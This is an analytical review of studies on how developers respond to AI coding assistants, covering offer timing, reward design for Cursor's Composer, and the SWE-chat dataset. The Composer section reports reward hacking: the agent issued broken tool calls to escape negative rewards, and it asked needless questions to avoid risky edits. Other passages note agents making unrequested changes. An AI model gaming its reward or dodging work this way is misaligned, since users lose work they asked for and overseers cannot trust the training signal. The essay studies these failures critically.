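An offer can also fail because it comes at a bad time. ProAIDE, which offers code reviews through small notifications, provides some evidence on this because it made offers at three different points in a developer's work. JetBrains built it into Fleet, a code editor. Kuo and colleagues recorded how professional developers responded during their normal work, over five working days each between 7 May and 3 June 2025. The logs cover 229 offers on 18 machines. Fifteen developers completed the study, which also included a short daily survey and a longer one at the end.

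ProAIDE made the first kind of offer when a developer asked Fleet's AI to edit code and a language model judged the request too vague, such as "make this better". The second kind came after a developer declined an edit from the AI. ProAIDE treated this as a sign that the developer still needed something, and offered alternatives. The third came after a commit, when ProAIDE offered in a notification to review the changes.

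| Trigger | Offers | Taken up | Approximate 95% confidence interval | Dismissed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 155 | 52% | 44–60% | 48% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 35 | 46% | 30–62% | 54% |
| Declined edit | 39 | 31% | 19–46% | 69% |

The intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats every offer as independent, and the offers came from only 18 machines. For example, one developer who committed 20 times and never wanted a review would account for 13% of the post-commit offers.

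### Was it the timing?

Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing strongly affects how receptive developers are. A developer who has just committed code has finished a piece of work and has attention to spare, unlike one in the middle of a task. They cite earlier research that found mental workload falls at boundaries between tasks. One participant described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" after a commit.

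Developers took up offers after declined edits less often than offers after commits, which fits this explanation. The difference is 21 percentage points, give or take about 16. But an ambiguous prompt also comes in the middle of a task, and developers took up those offers nearly as often as the ones after a commit, with a difference of about 6 points, give or take 18.

The clearest contrast is between the two mid-task triggers, where developers dismissed 62% of offers after a declined edit and 23% after an ambiguous prompt. Both offers followed the same editing command and appeared in a similar banner near the cursor, so the boundary between tasks can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a developer who has declined an edit has just seen the AI fail and doesn't want another suggestion from it. One participant said these offers felt "like advertisement".

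Some of the offers may also have been redundant. Kuo's master's thesis on the same study, *Proactive AI in IDEs* (2025), reports that developers often dismissed offers when they already had a chat with the AI in progress. Another participant wanted ProAIDE to take more initiative by moving straight to the chat, without asking, after he or she declined an edit.

The offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, ProAIDE reviewed finished changes in a fairly prescriptive style, while its other two kinds of offer were more exploratory. Developers may prefer reviews to alternative edits regardless of timing.

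The study's rules may have raised all three rates. Kuo asked participants to commit code and use the editing command so that the offers would appear, and gave those who completed the surveys a $150 gift card or a software subscription. The 15 who finished had to fill in at least 75 daily surveys between them, and developers took up only about 109 offers in total. Participants could complete a survey without opening an offer, but some probably opened one because they were in a study.

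Random assignment would separate the effect of timing from other factors. After each declined edit, the software could randomly either make its offer at once or hold the same offer until the next commit. Kuo and colleagues had 39 declined edits in total. An 80% chance of detecting a 21-point gap would require about 80 in each group, and more if a few developers supplied most of them.

This study's best evidence on timing is still what the early testers, seven JetBrains developers, said about refusing suggestions while switching tasks. One also preferred to write code first and optimise it later. These conversations led the designers to add the offer after a commit.

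### Changing only the delay

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025), a study of inline completions, comes closer to changing only the timing. It varied how long its plugin waited before showing a suggestion. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their behaviour.

The adaptive version first uses a language model to judge, once a minute, whether the developer is writing new code or debugging. It then sets the delay with the formula:

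D = D_base × (1 − K · S)

When a developer is writing new code, D_base is 1.1 seconds and K is 0.273. S depends on the share of suggestions the developer accepted in the last minute, from −1 if they accepted none to +1 if they accepted all. The delay therefore ranges from 0.8 seconds when the developer accepts every suggestion to 1.4 seconds when they accept none, and it can change by at most 0.1 seconds per minute. During debugging, when developers are more sensitive to interruption, the range is 1.0 to 1.6 seconds.

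"Blind rejections", in which the developer refuses a suggestion without reading it, fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. They typically happen when a suggestion arrives just as the developer starts typing again. This drop can explain only a little of the rise in the acceptance rate. Removing all blind rejections and changing nothing else would have raised the rate only from 4.9% to about 5.3%.

Most of the improvement probably came from the plugin skipping requests when the developer kept typing through the delay. Al Awad and colleagues report that the load on their servers fell by 75%. If the number of suggestions fell by the same proportion, the plugin would have shown 25 for every 100 it used to show. Developers would have accepted between four and five of those 25, about as many as before, and refusals would have fallen from 95 to about 20.

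As in the same team's filter study, nine developers used the versions one after another, so some of the rise may be due to practice. This is still better evidence on this point than ProAIDE's, because the kind of help stayed the same while the delay changed.

A developer who stops typing may be thinking, so an assistant that waits for a pause can still interrupt. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes this sometimes happening with Codellaborator, an earlier programming assistant that made suggestions after a period of inactivity. The paper also reports on a study in which an assistant that chose when to offer help made programmers more productive, but they preferred it to an ordinary assistant only when it limited and spaced out its interruptions.

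### Dismissing an offer and ignoring it

ProAIDE's log records dismissed and ignored offers separately, and the distinction changes the comparison between the mid-task triggers. Developers dismissed or ignored 69% of offers after a declined edit and 54% after an ambiguous prompt, a 15-point gap that could easily be chance in samples this small. The gap in dismissals alone is 39 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points.

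An ignored offer is harder to interpret. Developers ignored 31% of the offers that followed an ambiguous prompt, but according to Kuo, in some of these cases they reworded the prompt instead of opening the chat. A developer who rewrites a prompt after seeing that it was too vague has benefited from the notification. If every ignored offer in this group had led to such a rewrite, 77% of the offers would have helped or at least interested the developer, instead of 46%.

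The filter study by Al Awad and colleagues loses this information, as RLinf's ten-second rule does, because it counted 30 seconds of inactivity as a rejection. Its adaptive delay treats a minute with no responses the same as a minute in which the developer refused every suggestion.

The difference also matters if a company trains a model on the log. Suppose an offer that the developer takes up scores 0.75 and any other offer scores −0.25, as in the Cursor example. Offers after a declined edit would then average 0.06, so the model would keep making them, even though developers dismissed most of them. If a dismissed offer scored −0.50 and an ignored one still scored −0.25, the average would be −0.10 and the model would learn to stop making them. Offers after an ambiguous prompt would still average 0.15.

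Those penalties are invented, and dismissing an offer doesn't always show a stronger objection than ignoring it. ProAIDE's post-commit notification appeared in the top right corner, where a developer could easily leave it alone. The other offers appeared near the cursor, where a developer might close a banner just to get it out of the way. It is therefore safest to compare dismissal rates between offers that appear in the same place, as the two mid-task ones did.

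### After the developer opened the offer

Taking up an offer only meant opening the chat to see ProAIDE's suggestions. The 52% figure after commits therefore measures how often developers were willing to look at a review before they knew whether it was any good.

In the final survey, only 27% of the 15 participants, or four people, agreed that the suggestions were reliable. The thesis gives 31.8%, which fits seven people out of 22 but no whole number out of 15, so the exact share is uncertain. The others may have been neutral, since the scale had a middle option. Still, about two thirds said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster. Both results can be true, because unreliable suggestions can still save time if the good ones are easy to recognise.

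Two developers described problems with offers that would count as successes in the log, because both had accepted them. One found the suggestions fairly helpful but said that applying them "messed up the code file", and had to copy the suggestions out, undo the changes and paste the suggestions back in the right place. The other opened a review and got a summary of their own changes presented as suggestions.

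Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to respond to a suggestion in the chat. The average was 45.4 seconds when ProAIDE had started the chat and 101.4 seconds when the developer had. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand.

But timing ended only when the developer accepted or copied the suggestion, so neither average includes time spent reading and rejecting suggestions, which is the main burden of unwanted help. The comparison includes 33 cases from chats that ProAIDE started, though developers opened roughly 109 of its offers. The thesis left out response times over ten minutes, so there were probably a few more acceptances, but developers seem to have used nothing from many of the offers they opened.

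The mix of suggestions also differed. In chats that developers started, 42% of the timed suggestions were example snippets, which a developer has to adapt, compared with 15% in chats that ProAIDE started. Most of the rest were patches that the editor could apply directly. The mix could explain the whole difference in time only if patches took about 14 seconds on average and snippets about 222, whoever started the chat. That gap seems extreme, so the mix probably explains only part of the difference. Developers may also ask for help with harder problems than a routine review finds.

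The reported p-value of 0.0016 adds little. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched pairs, such as the same person's times under two conditions. Kuo and colleagues made the groups equal in size by drawing 33 chats at random from the 50 that developers had started, but this didn't match each chat to a related one in the other group.

### Who was still using it on day five

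The share of offers that developers took up stayed roughly stable over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues see as evidence that the interest wasn't just novelty. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If the developers who disliked ProAIDE stopped using it first, the log would be missing refusals they would have made later, and that could have kept the share stable.

In that case, the rate should have gone up. Suppose that on the first day ten developers take up 40% of their offers and the other eight take up 65%. If everyone gets the same number of offers, the overall rate is 51%. If the first ten then stop using the assistant and the overall rate is still 51% on day five, the remaining eight, who were the most interested at first, have dropped from 65% to 51% without changing the average.

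It isn't clear that most of the ten gave up, though. Fifteen developers completed surveys on at least five days. If each used one machine, at least seven of those fifteen were not active on day five in the machine log. They could open the survey from a link, and may have completed it on days when ProAIDE made no offers. Eight developers kept using the assistant after the required period.

The surveys have a similar gap. Of the 29 developers who qualified for the study, 18 used ProAIDE, and the final results include only the 15 who finished. Anyone who stopped early because they disliked it would probably have rated it lower.

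Comparing the eight remaining machines with their first-day results would show whether interest had lasted. A company with more users could follow everyone who starts in a given week and report both how many switch the feature off and the acceptance rate among those who keep it on.

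## Cursor Composer: what happened when undone edits were penalised

Composer is Cursor's own model for its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company extended live training by reward (reinforcement learning, or RL) from Tab to this agent. A Tab suggestion usually gets one quick reaction, but an agent's edit may change five files, and the user may keep three, rewrite one and complain about the last. Cursor had to turn these mixed reactions into a single reward, and for a time Composer learned from it to avoid editing.

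### From a user's reaction to a new checkpoint

Each training cycle starts with people using the current version of the model. Software in the editor records how they respond to it, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards. Cursor then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and tests the new version internally. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. As with Tab, the short cycle means that users are reacting to the model Cursor is about to change.

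Cursor also trains Composer on simulated tasks, but Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person supervising the agent. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, however, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, explains that simulation lets the model try the same task 16 or 128 times, so training can compare good attempts with bad ones. In live training, the user sees only one attempt, and if they undo it, Cursor can't tell whether a different attempt would have worked or the task was too hard for the model. The rewards are therefore noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions.

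Cursor hasn't published its reward formula. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the model's edits.

Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its agent, which give a better idea of what Cursor can observe. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain after fixed intervals of unstated length. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a good sign, and pasting in an error report is a bad one. The training rewards probably resemble these measures, with a penalty when the user undoes an edit.

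### A small improvement, with no baseline

Cursor A/B tested the training on Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the confidence intervals, the number of users, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. If the changes are relative, a starting persistence rate of 80% would have risen to 81.8%, and a starting rate of 100 dissatisfied replies per thousand requests would have fallen to about 97.

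The gain from live training is respectable compared with the result of an earlier Cursor test. Heule, Jia and Naman Jain (2025), in *Improving agent with semantic search*, compared agents with and without a tool that finds code by meaning. The tool raised code retention by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files.

But a persistence rate can rise without any edit getting better, because it counts only the edits the model makes. Suppose Composer makes 80 routine edits, which users keep 95% of the time, and 20 risky ones, which they keep 40% of the time. Users keep 84 of the 100. If the model asks questions instead of making four of the risky edits, users keep an average of 82.4 out of 96, or 85.8%, a relative rise of 2.2%. That is almost the whole reported gain. Dissatisfied replies might also fall, because some users would be answering a question instead of reacting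 to an edit they didn't want.

At one point, Composer did learn to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor later corrected this, so the improvement in the test may well be real, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran the test before or after the correction, or how often each version made edits. That rate would be the most useful number to add to their results.

### Broken tool calls

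An agent reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, short instructions that other software carries out. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of Composer's training. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce this pattern without any plan by the model. The probabilities of the model's possible actions add up to 100%, so when training makes a failed valid attempt less likely, it makes other actions more likely, including broken calls. Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so training did not penalise those calls. On easy tasks, valid attempts usually succeed, so training makes them more likely and broken calls less likely. Over many rounds, broken calls would become common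 only on tasks where the model usually fails.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Discarding them had left a group of failures out of the reward, though it had probably looked like harmless data cleaning.

### Questions instead of edits

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid overeager editing. But a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the editing rate would have kept falling steeply.

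A simple reward with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a kept edit earns +1, an undone edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the user would keep the edit with probability p, the expected reward for editing is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for editing, 2p − 1, is below zero when p is less than 0.5, so the model does better by asking, which earns zero. If asking earns −0.3 instead, editing is better when 2p − 1 > −0.3, which lowers the threshold to 0.35. Tab's training has the same kind of threshold, but the alternative there is to show nothing rather than to ask a question.

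| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Expected reward for editing | Best action if a question earns 0 | Best action if a question earns −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | Ask | Ask |
| 40% | −0.2 | Ask | Edit |
| 60% | +0.2 | Edit | Edit |

If asking questions carries no penalty, the model answers 100 requests in the 40% row with 100 questions and no edits. It gets a perfect score on a measure of undone edits because users have nothing to undo, but they have had to read all those questions and have gone without 40 edits they would have kept. A signal that records only the harm from acting therefore rewards the model for doing too little.

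In this example the model still edits when p is above 0.5, so its editing rate would fall and then settle, whereas Composer's apparently would not have settled. One possible reason is that Cursor's reward penalised undone edits but gave too little for kept ones. If a kept edit earned only 0.1, the threshold would be 1/1.1, or 91%, and if it earned nothing, editing could never increase the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the quirk was, only that they changed the reward and the editing rate stabilised.

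### What a question should cost

The 0.35 threshold holds only if the interaction ends with the model's question, but usually the user answers and the model then edits. If the answer raises the chance that the user keeps the edit from p to q, asking first has an expected reward of 2q − 1 − 0.3, so it is better than editing immediately only if q − p is more than 0.15.

For example, an agent told to delete "the old logs" may have a 40% chance of picking the right folder. Asking which folder the user means could raise that to 90%, which is easily worth a penalty for asking. Asking "Shall I go ahead?" isn't worth the penalty, because the agent would learn nothing about the folder from the answer. If questions carry no penalty, though, the model gains by asking whenever an answer would help even slightly.

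A flat price still treats a useful question and a pointless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a price that depends on the question:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer should be, from 0 to 10. A language model scores both. v is low if the user has already answered the question or the agent could look the answer up. The penalty for an easily readable question (r = 18) would be 1.2 if it asked for something important that only the user knows (v = 9), but 2.0 if it asked the user to confirm something obvious (v = 1).

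Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the models to between one and three questions per task cut the total effort required of users, as estimated by a formula, by 36–73%. The models kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. Many of the questions were evidently of little use, but the loss of up to 14% of the reward means that some were needed. When people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the formula 75% of the time, excluding ties, about which took more effort. That supports basing the penalty on more than the number of questions, though shop customers and programmers may find different questions annoying.

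*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports similar evidence from programming. A small model trained to ask clarifying questions about software tasks matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with rewards and penalties for its questions. The agent earned a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy for a simulated user to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user had to think about and then couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that required extra work, such as inspecting the code.

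They also trained a version without the penalty on questions, and tested both on vague bug reports where the agent had to find the functions that needed changing. With the penalty, 75.6% of sessions took little effort from the user. Without it, only 37.8% did, which was worse than the 43.7% before any training. Accuracy at finding the functions hardly differed, at 56.3 out of 100 with the penalty and 53.4 without it, so a company that measured only task success would have missed most of the added burden.

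The effort measure also penalises asking too little. If the agent responds to a vague request with a wrong solution without asking any questions, the session counts as high-effort because the user has to find and fix the mistake. Cursor would need to penalise both too many questions and too few to avoid replacing needless questions with unwanted edits.

### Do real users expose the exploits?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that these exploits are also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

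The argument depends mostly on that "if". An exploit is possible only where the reward differs from what users want, and it did in both of Composer's cases. The broken calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had removed those sessions from training. Users may also have been tired of the questions, but the reward still favoured asking. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring, so its staff were watching a number outside the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls, but they couldn't have done so from the reward, which left those examples out.

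Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that during simulated training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal, and added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor also has an "eager editing" test, which checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. Real users supply evidence that a simulation lacks, but someone still has to monitor for it.

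Tests before each release may miss a slow change if they compare each version only with the one before. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week. If each version edited 1% less often than the last, every change would look harmless, but the editing rate would fall by 28% over the week.

Watching several measures is a partial defence. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says the company looks for consistent movement across a set of measures and doesn't optimise for any single one. This works best if the measures miss different problems. Persistence and the rate of dissatisfied replies could both improve while the model asked more needless questions, so the editing rate is needed too.

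Users also can't catch a bad edit unless they look at it. *The Pulse*, a newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, reports Cursor data showing that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month. Some of them may still review the code later, but an edit can persist whether somebody has approved it or nobody has read it.

### What an hour of feedback misses

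Most Composer sessions are short, and Cursor gets the user's reaction within an hour of an edit. By then the user has had time to undo an obvious mistake or complain about a failed test, but often no colleague has reviewed the change and no customer has run into a bug. An unrequested file that the user hasn't noticed after an hour probably counts as a kept edit, so the reward may encourage the unwanted initiative it is supposed to discourage.

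*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written with Claude Code, another coding agent. The paper calls it an open question whether such acceptance rates lead to lasting productivity or hide a gradual loss of quality.

Waiting longer would conflict with the five-hour cycle. If a user discovers a bug after two days, Cursor may already have released nine newer versions. The company could still train on the late reaction to an old model, but this makes training harder and raises the risk of over-optimising. Cursor could instead keep the fast reward and check it against later outcomes, for example by following a random sample of kept edits for a month.

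Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete result instead of one edit. Cassano says Cursor is shortening its update cycle for now but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

A verdict on the complete result may be a clearer sign of whether the task succeeded, but it gives less information about each step. If an agent works for three hours and adds one unwanted helper function, a satisfied user may accept everything, and the function is rewarded along with the rest. Cursor met this problem with tool errors when it trained Composer 2.5. One bad call among hundreds hardly affected the final reward, so Cursor inserted a written hint at the point of the mistake and trained the model on that step separately. The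 same method could target an unrequested edit, but only if Cursor could tell that the user didn't want it.

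## SWE-chat: what developers keep, delete and correct

Cursor's data on which Composer edits its users keep is private, but SWE-chat makes a similar record public. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, with about 229,000 user prompts, from more than 700 public repositories (online project folders that include the code's history). About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

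The developers in SWE-chat installed a tool, made by the company Entire.io, that saves each conversation with the agent and links it to the resulting commit. The tool also marks every committed line as written by the agent or by a person. Baumann and colleagues can therefore compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept.

The sessions come from only 589 people, about 30 each on average, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The users are early adopters who agreed to publish their work. The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent in technical detail, so less demanding users might delete and complain less.

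### Following a line to the commit

To see what happened to the agent's code, Baumann and colleagues start with each file as it was before the agent edited it and replay the agent's edits in order. After each edit, a program compares the file with its previous state and tags every line as already there or written by the agent. It then checks which of the agent's lines are in the commit.

| Type of session | Reached the commit | Replaced by the agent itself | Rewritten by the developer | Deleted by the developer | Survival rate of the agent's final version |
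|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.4% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 29.8% | 65.4% |
| Shared work | 55.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 31.7% | 62.6% |
| Agent wrote nearly everything | 65.0% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 26.7% | 69.9% |

The fourth column is what remains after subtracting the other three reported shares. The headline figure of 59.4% is the "coding efficiency". Unlike the survival rate in the last column, it also counts lines the agent later replaced.

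Developers' deletions account for nearly three quarters of the lost code, where a "deletion" is any line that was in the agent's last version but not in the commit. These lines may be unwanted or broken code, but they may also be debugging output that was no longer needed. Code can also count as deleted when a developer moves it to another file or restructures it, so the figure somewhat overstates how much of the agent's work was useless.

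Users also rejected some of the 8.1% that the agent replaced itself, since Baumann and colleagues say this typically happens when a user objects and tells the agent to redo something.

The table also excludes "human-only" sessions, in which a person wrote every committed line. In many of these, the agent probably just answered questions or ran commands. But they also include sessions in which the developer deleted all the agent's code and committed their own, so the average survival rate leaves out cases where survival was 0%.

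The data omit sessions in which the developer committed nothing. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could affect another measure, a language model's rating of each session's success from 0 to 100. The average rating is 73.2, but it would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions that deserved a zero made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. The same calculation for code, assuming that the missing sessions produced as much code per session as the others, would lower the 59.4% to 53.5% if they made up 10% of the total and to 47.5% if they made up 20%.

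Sessions are also hard to match to commits, because one session can lead to several commits and several sessions can contribute to one. Baumann and colleagues use only the sessions whose lines they can match unambiguously, which were 48.6% of sessions in the April release. Long, tangled sessions may be harder to match, and developers may throw away more code in them.

### How a model labels pushback

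Developers sometimes explain in their messages why they deleted lines. Baumann and colleagues split each session into turns, each consisting of one user prompt and everything the agent does in response. Users can object by interrupting the agent while it is working, which the log records directly, or by sending a critical message after it has finished. A language model labels each message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback, based on the conversation up to that point.

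In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. A company that counted only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of the recorded objections.

To validate the labels, two researchers agreed on the rules using 10 messages, then labelled 90 more separately. They agreed on whether a message was pushback in 85 of the 90, and on the exact category in 80. They then settled their disagreements, which gave them 100 labelled messages for testing language models.

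GPT-5.4 matched 83 of these 100 labels on whether a message was pushback, and Qwen3.5-9B matched 79. Labelling is expensive because the model has to read the whole preceding conversation each time, so Baumann and colleagues chose Qwen, which was cheaper. They tried several versions of the instructions on the same 100 messages and reported the best result for each model, so the 79% is probably a little optimistic.

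Errors at this rate could change the headline figure considerably. If the model mislabels 21% of messages with pushback and 21% of those without, a measured rate of 45.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 43%. If all its errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%. False alarms may well be the more common error, because the model is instructed to lean towards pushback in uncertain cases where the message contains words such as "wrong", "undo" or "I said". Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

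Pushback also doesn't mean that a session failed. The model that rates success gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50. Developers often get what they want by correcting the agent several times, particularly when they can't fully describe it beforehand. Pushback made up 74% of one group of prompts about the visual design of apps and websites. Someone who asks for a wider button and then finds it too wide may not be unhappy with the agent.

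### Why the April figures were different

In the April 2026 release, which covered 6,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues reported that 44% of agent-written code reached commits and that users objected in 44% of turns. By September, the share of code reaching commits had risen by 15 percentage points and the share of turns with objections by 6.

An appendix to the September version lists the changes but doesn't explain them. One possibility is that agents got better and developers kept more of the agents' code. If every session counted equally and the method stayed the same, the roughly 12,000 newer sessions would have to average about 67% to raise the overall figure from 44% to 59.4%. That would be a big improvement in a few months, and it would have happened while users were objecting more often.

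A shift towards sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything can't explain the rise either, because such sessions made up 41% of both releases. Even if every developer had switched from shared work to letting the agent write nearly everything, the 9-point difference between the two kinds of session in September would account for less than two thirds of the increase.

The details suggest that pushback rose because the data or the labels changed. Users objected after the agent had finished in 39% of turns in April and 45.7% in September, while interruptions stayed at around 5%, so the whole increase is in the part that a language model labels. Baumann and colleagues also report that the rates of interruption and pushback were "relatively stable" from January to September. If so, the figures for the early months must have changed too, either because the researchers later found more sessions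 from those months or because they processed the old ones differently.

Whatever caused the difference, neither 44% nor 59.4% is a good estimate of how much agent-written code developers in general keep. The result moved by 15 points when the dataset tripled in size, and it could easily move as much again with a different group of developers. For the same reason, the two releases are weak evidence that agents are improving.

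### Unwanted work and faulty work

No label covers only unrequested additions, and objections to the same addition can get different labels. If the agent adds a helper function and the developer writes, "I only asked you to rename the variable," the message would probably be labeled a correction, because the developer is redirecting the agent. "Undo that" would be labeled a rejection.

In one example from the paper, a user asked Claude Code to update a README, the text file that explains a project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The user hadn't asked for the installation and evidently didn't want it, which makes it a failed initiative. But the model labels only messages that aren't interruptions, so this case has no category. It is counted only in the 4.5% of turns that were interrupted, along with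 interruptions made for any other reason.

In another example, a user reverts work that the agent has already committed and asks for a completely different approach. This user wanted the task done but rejected how the agent did it. A third user points out that the agent overlooked available data, which is an ordinary error. A company that treated all three as reasons to make its agent do less would be right about the first and probably wrong about the other two.

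Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores. The two most common problems were that the agent produced work or commits unrelated to the request, and that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. The unrelated work was unrequested, but the agent may have misread the prompt rather than decided to do something extra.

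Tang and colleagues classified 10.20% of the objections they studied as overreach. If the same share applied to SWE-chat's pushback, users would be objecting to overreach after about 5% of turns. This estimate is rough because the two studies define an objection differently, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. Even an accurate figure would leave out unwanted additions that users didn't notice and so never objected to.

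### Does higher survival mean better code?

Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. In these sessions, 65.0% of the code survives, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and agent share the coding. Taken alone, this suggests that agents do better when developers leave the coding to them.

Developers kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, but that code had more apparent security problems. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 new findings per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate of 0.15 for shared work.

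The researchers say that higher survival may reflect either better-targeted code or less scrutiny. Suppose an agent gives two developers the same 100 lines, including 10 that neither asked for and another 5 that contain a security flaw. The first developer reads everything and deletes those 15 lines, so 85% survive. The second commits all of it without reading it, so 100% survive. The second survival rate is higher even though the agent wrote the same code and the second developer kept the flaw and the unwanted lines. GitHub's count of accepted and retained characters has the same weakness.

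Part of the difference in survival may also come from how the sessions are grouped. If a developer replaces five of the agent's 100 lines with their own, the agent has written only 95% of the commit, so the session moves from vibe coding to shared work. Sessions where developers intervene are therefore more likely to be counted as shared work. Rewritten lines account for only 1 of the 9 points between the groups, but deletions account for 5, and a developer who deletes a function often writes something in its place, which can also move the session to the shared group.

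The difference in security flaws may partly reflect the projects people choose for vibe coding, such as new web applications, where there are more opportunities for this kind of flaw. In the April release, vibe-coded commits introduced 0.76 findings per 1,000 lines and removed 0.52, while shared work introduced 0.14 and removed 0.08. Because both rates were higher for vibe-coded commits, vibe coders were probably changing more security-related code. The ratio between the two groups' introduction rates has also dropped from about five to about three since April.

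Not every finding is a serious flaw, either. A third come from a single rule that flags automated build scripts for referring to outside code by a label the code's owner can later point to something else. This is a real risk, but a developer could read every line the agent wrote and still not consider it a mistake.

There is some evidence that vibe coders pay attention, too. In the April release, users pushed back after about 39% of turns regardless of how much code the agent wrote. Pushback shows that someone tried the result, but a developer can complain that a button doesn't work without looking at the code. An unrequested file or a subtle security flaw usually becomes visible only when someone reads the code. The log doesn't measure reading, and the researchers' estimate of session time leaves out idle periods longer than two minutes, when a careful developer might be reading the code.

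Since 78% of the users contributed more than one session, a better comparison could follow the same developer in the same project. If a developer kept more code in their vibe-coding sessions and those commits also had more findings, differences between people and projects couldn't explain the pattern. The developer might still choose vibe coding for easier or less important tasks, though, and that could explain it.

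### What changes as users gain experience

How closely people supervise an agent also depends on how long they have used it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. But experienced users also let it run more often without approving any individual actions, in over 40% of sessions by the time they had used it for 750 sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

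Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. If that is right, a rising interruption rate doesn't mean the agent is getting worse or users are less happy with it.

The move to automatic approval probably can't explain the whole increase. If experience didn't change how often users interrupt under each approval method, a shift from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when using automatic approval. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably behave differently in other ways. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

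Experienced users may also get more work out of each prompt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when they seemed to be an expert. If experience with Claude Code has a similar effect, a 5% interruption rate over 5 actions is 1% per action and a 9% rate over 12 actions is 0.75%, so experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per action. This is only an illustration, because the two studies define experience differently, but it shows that the direction of the trend can depend on the denominator.

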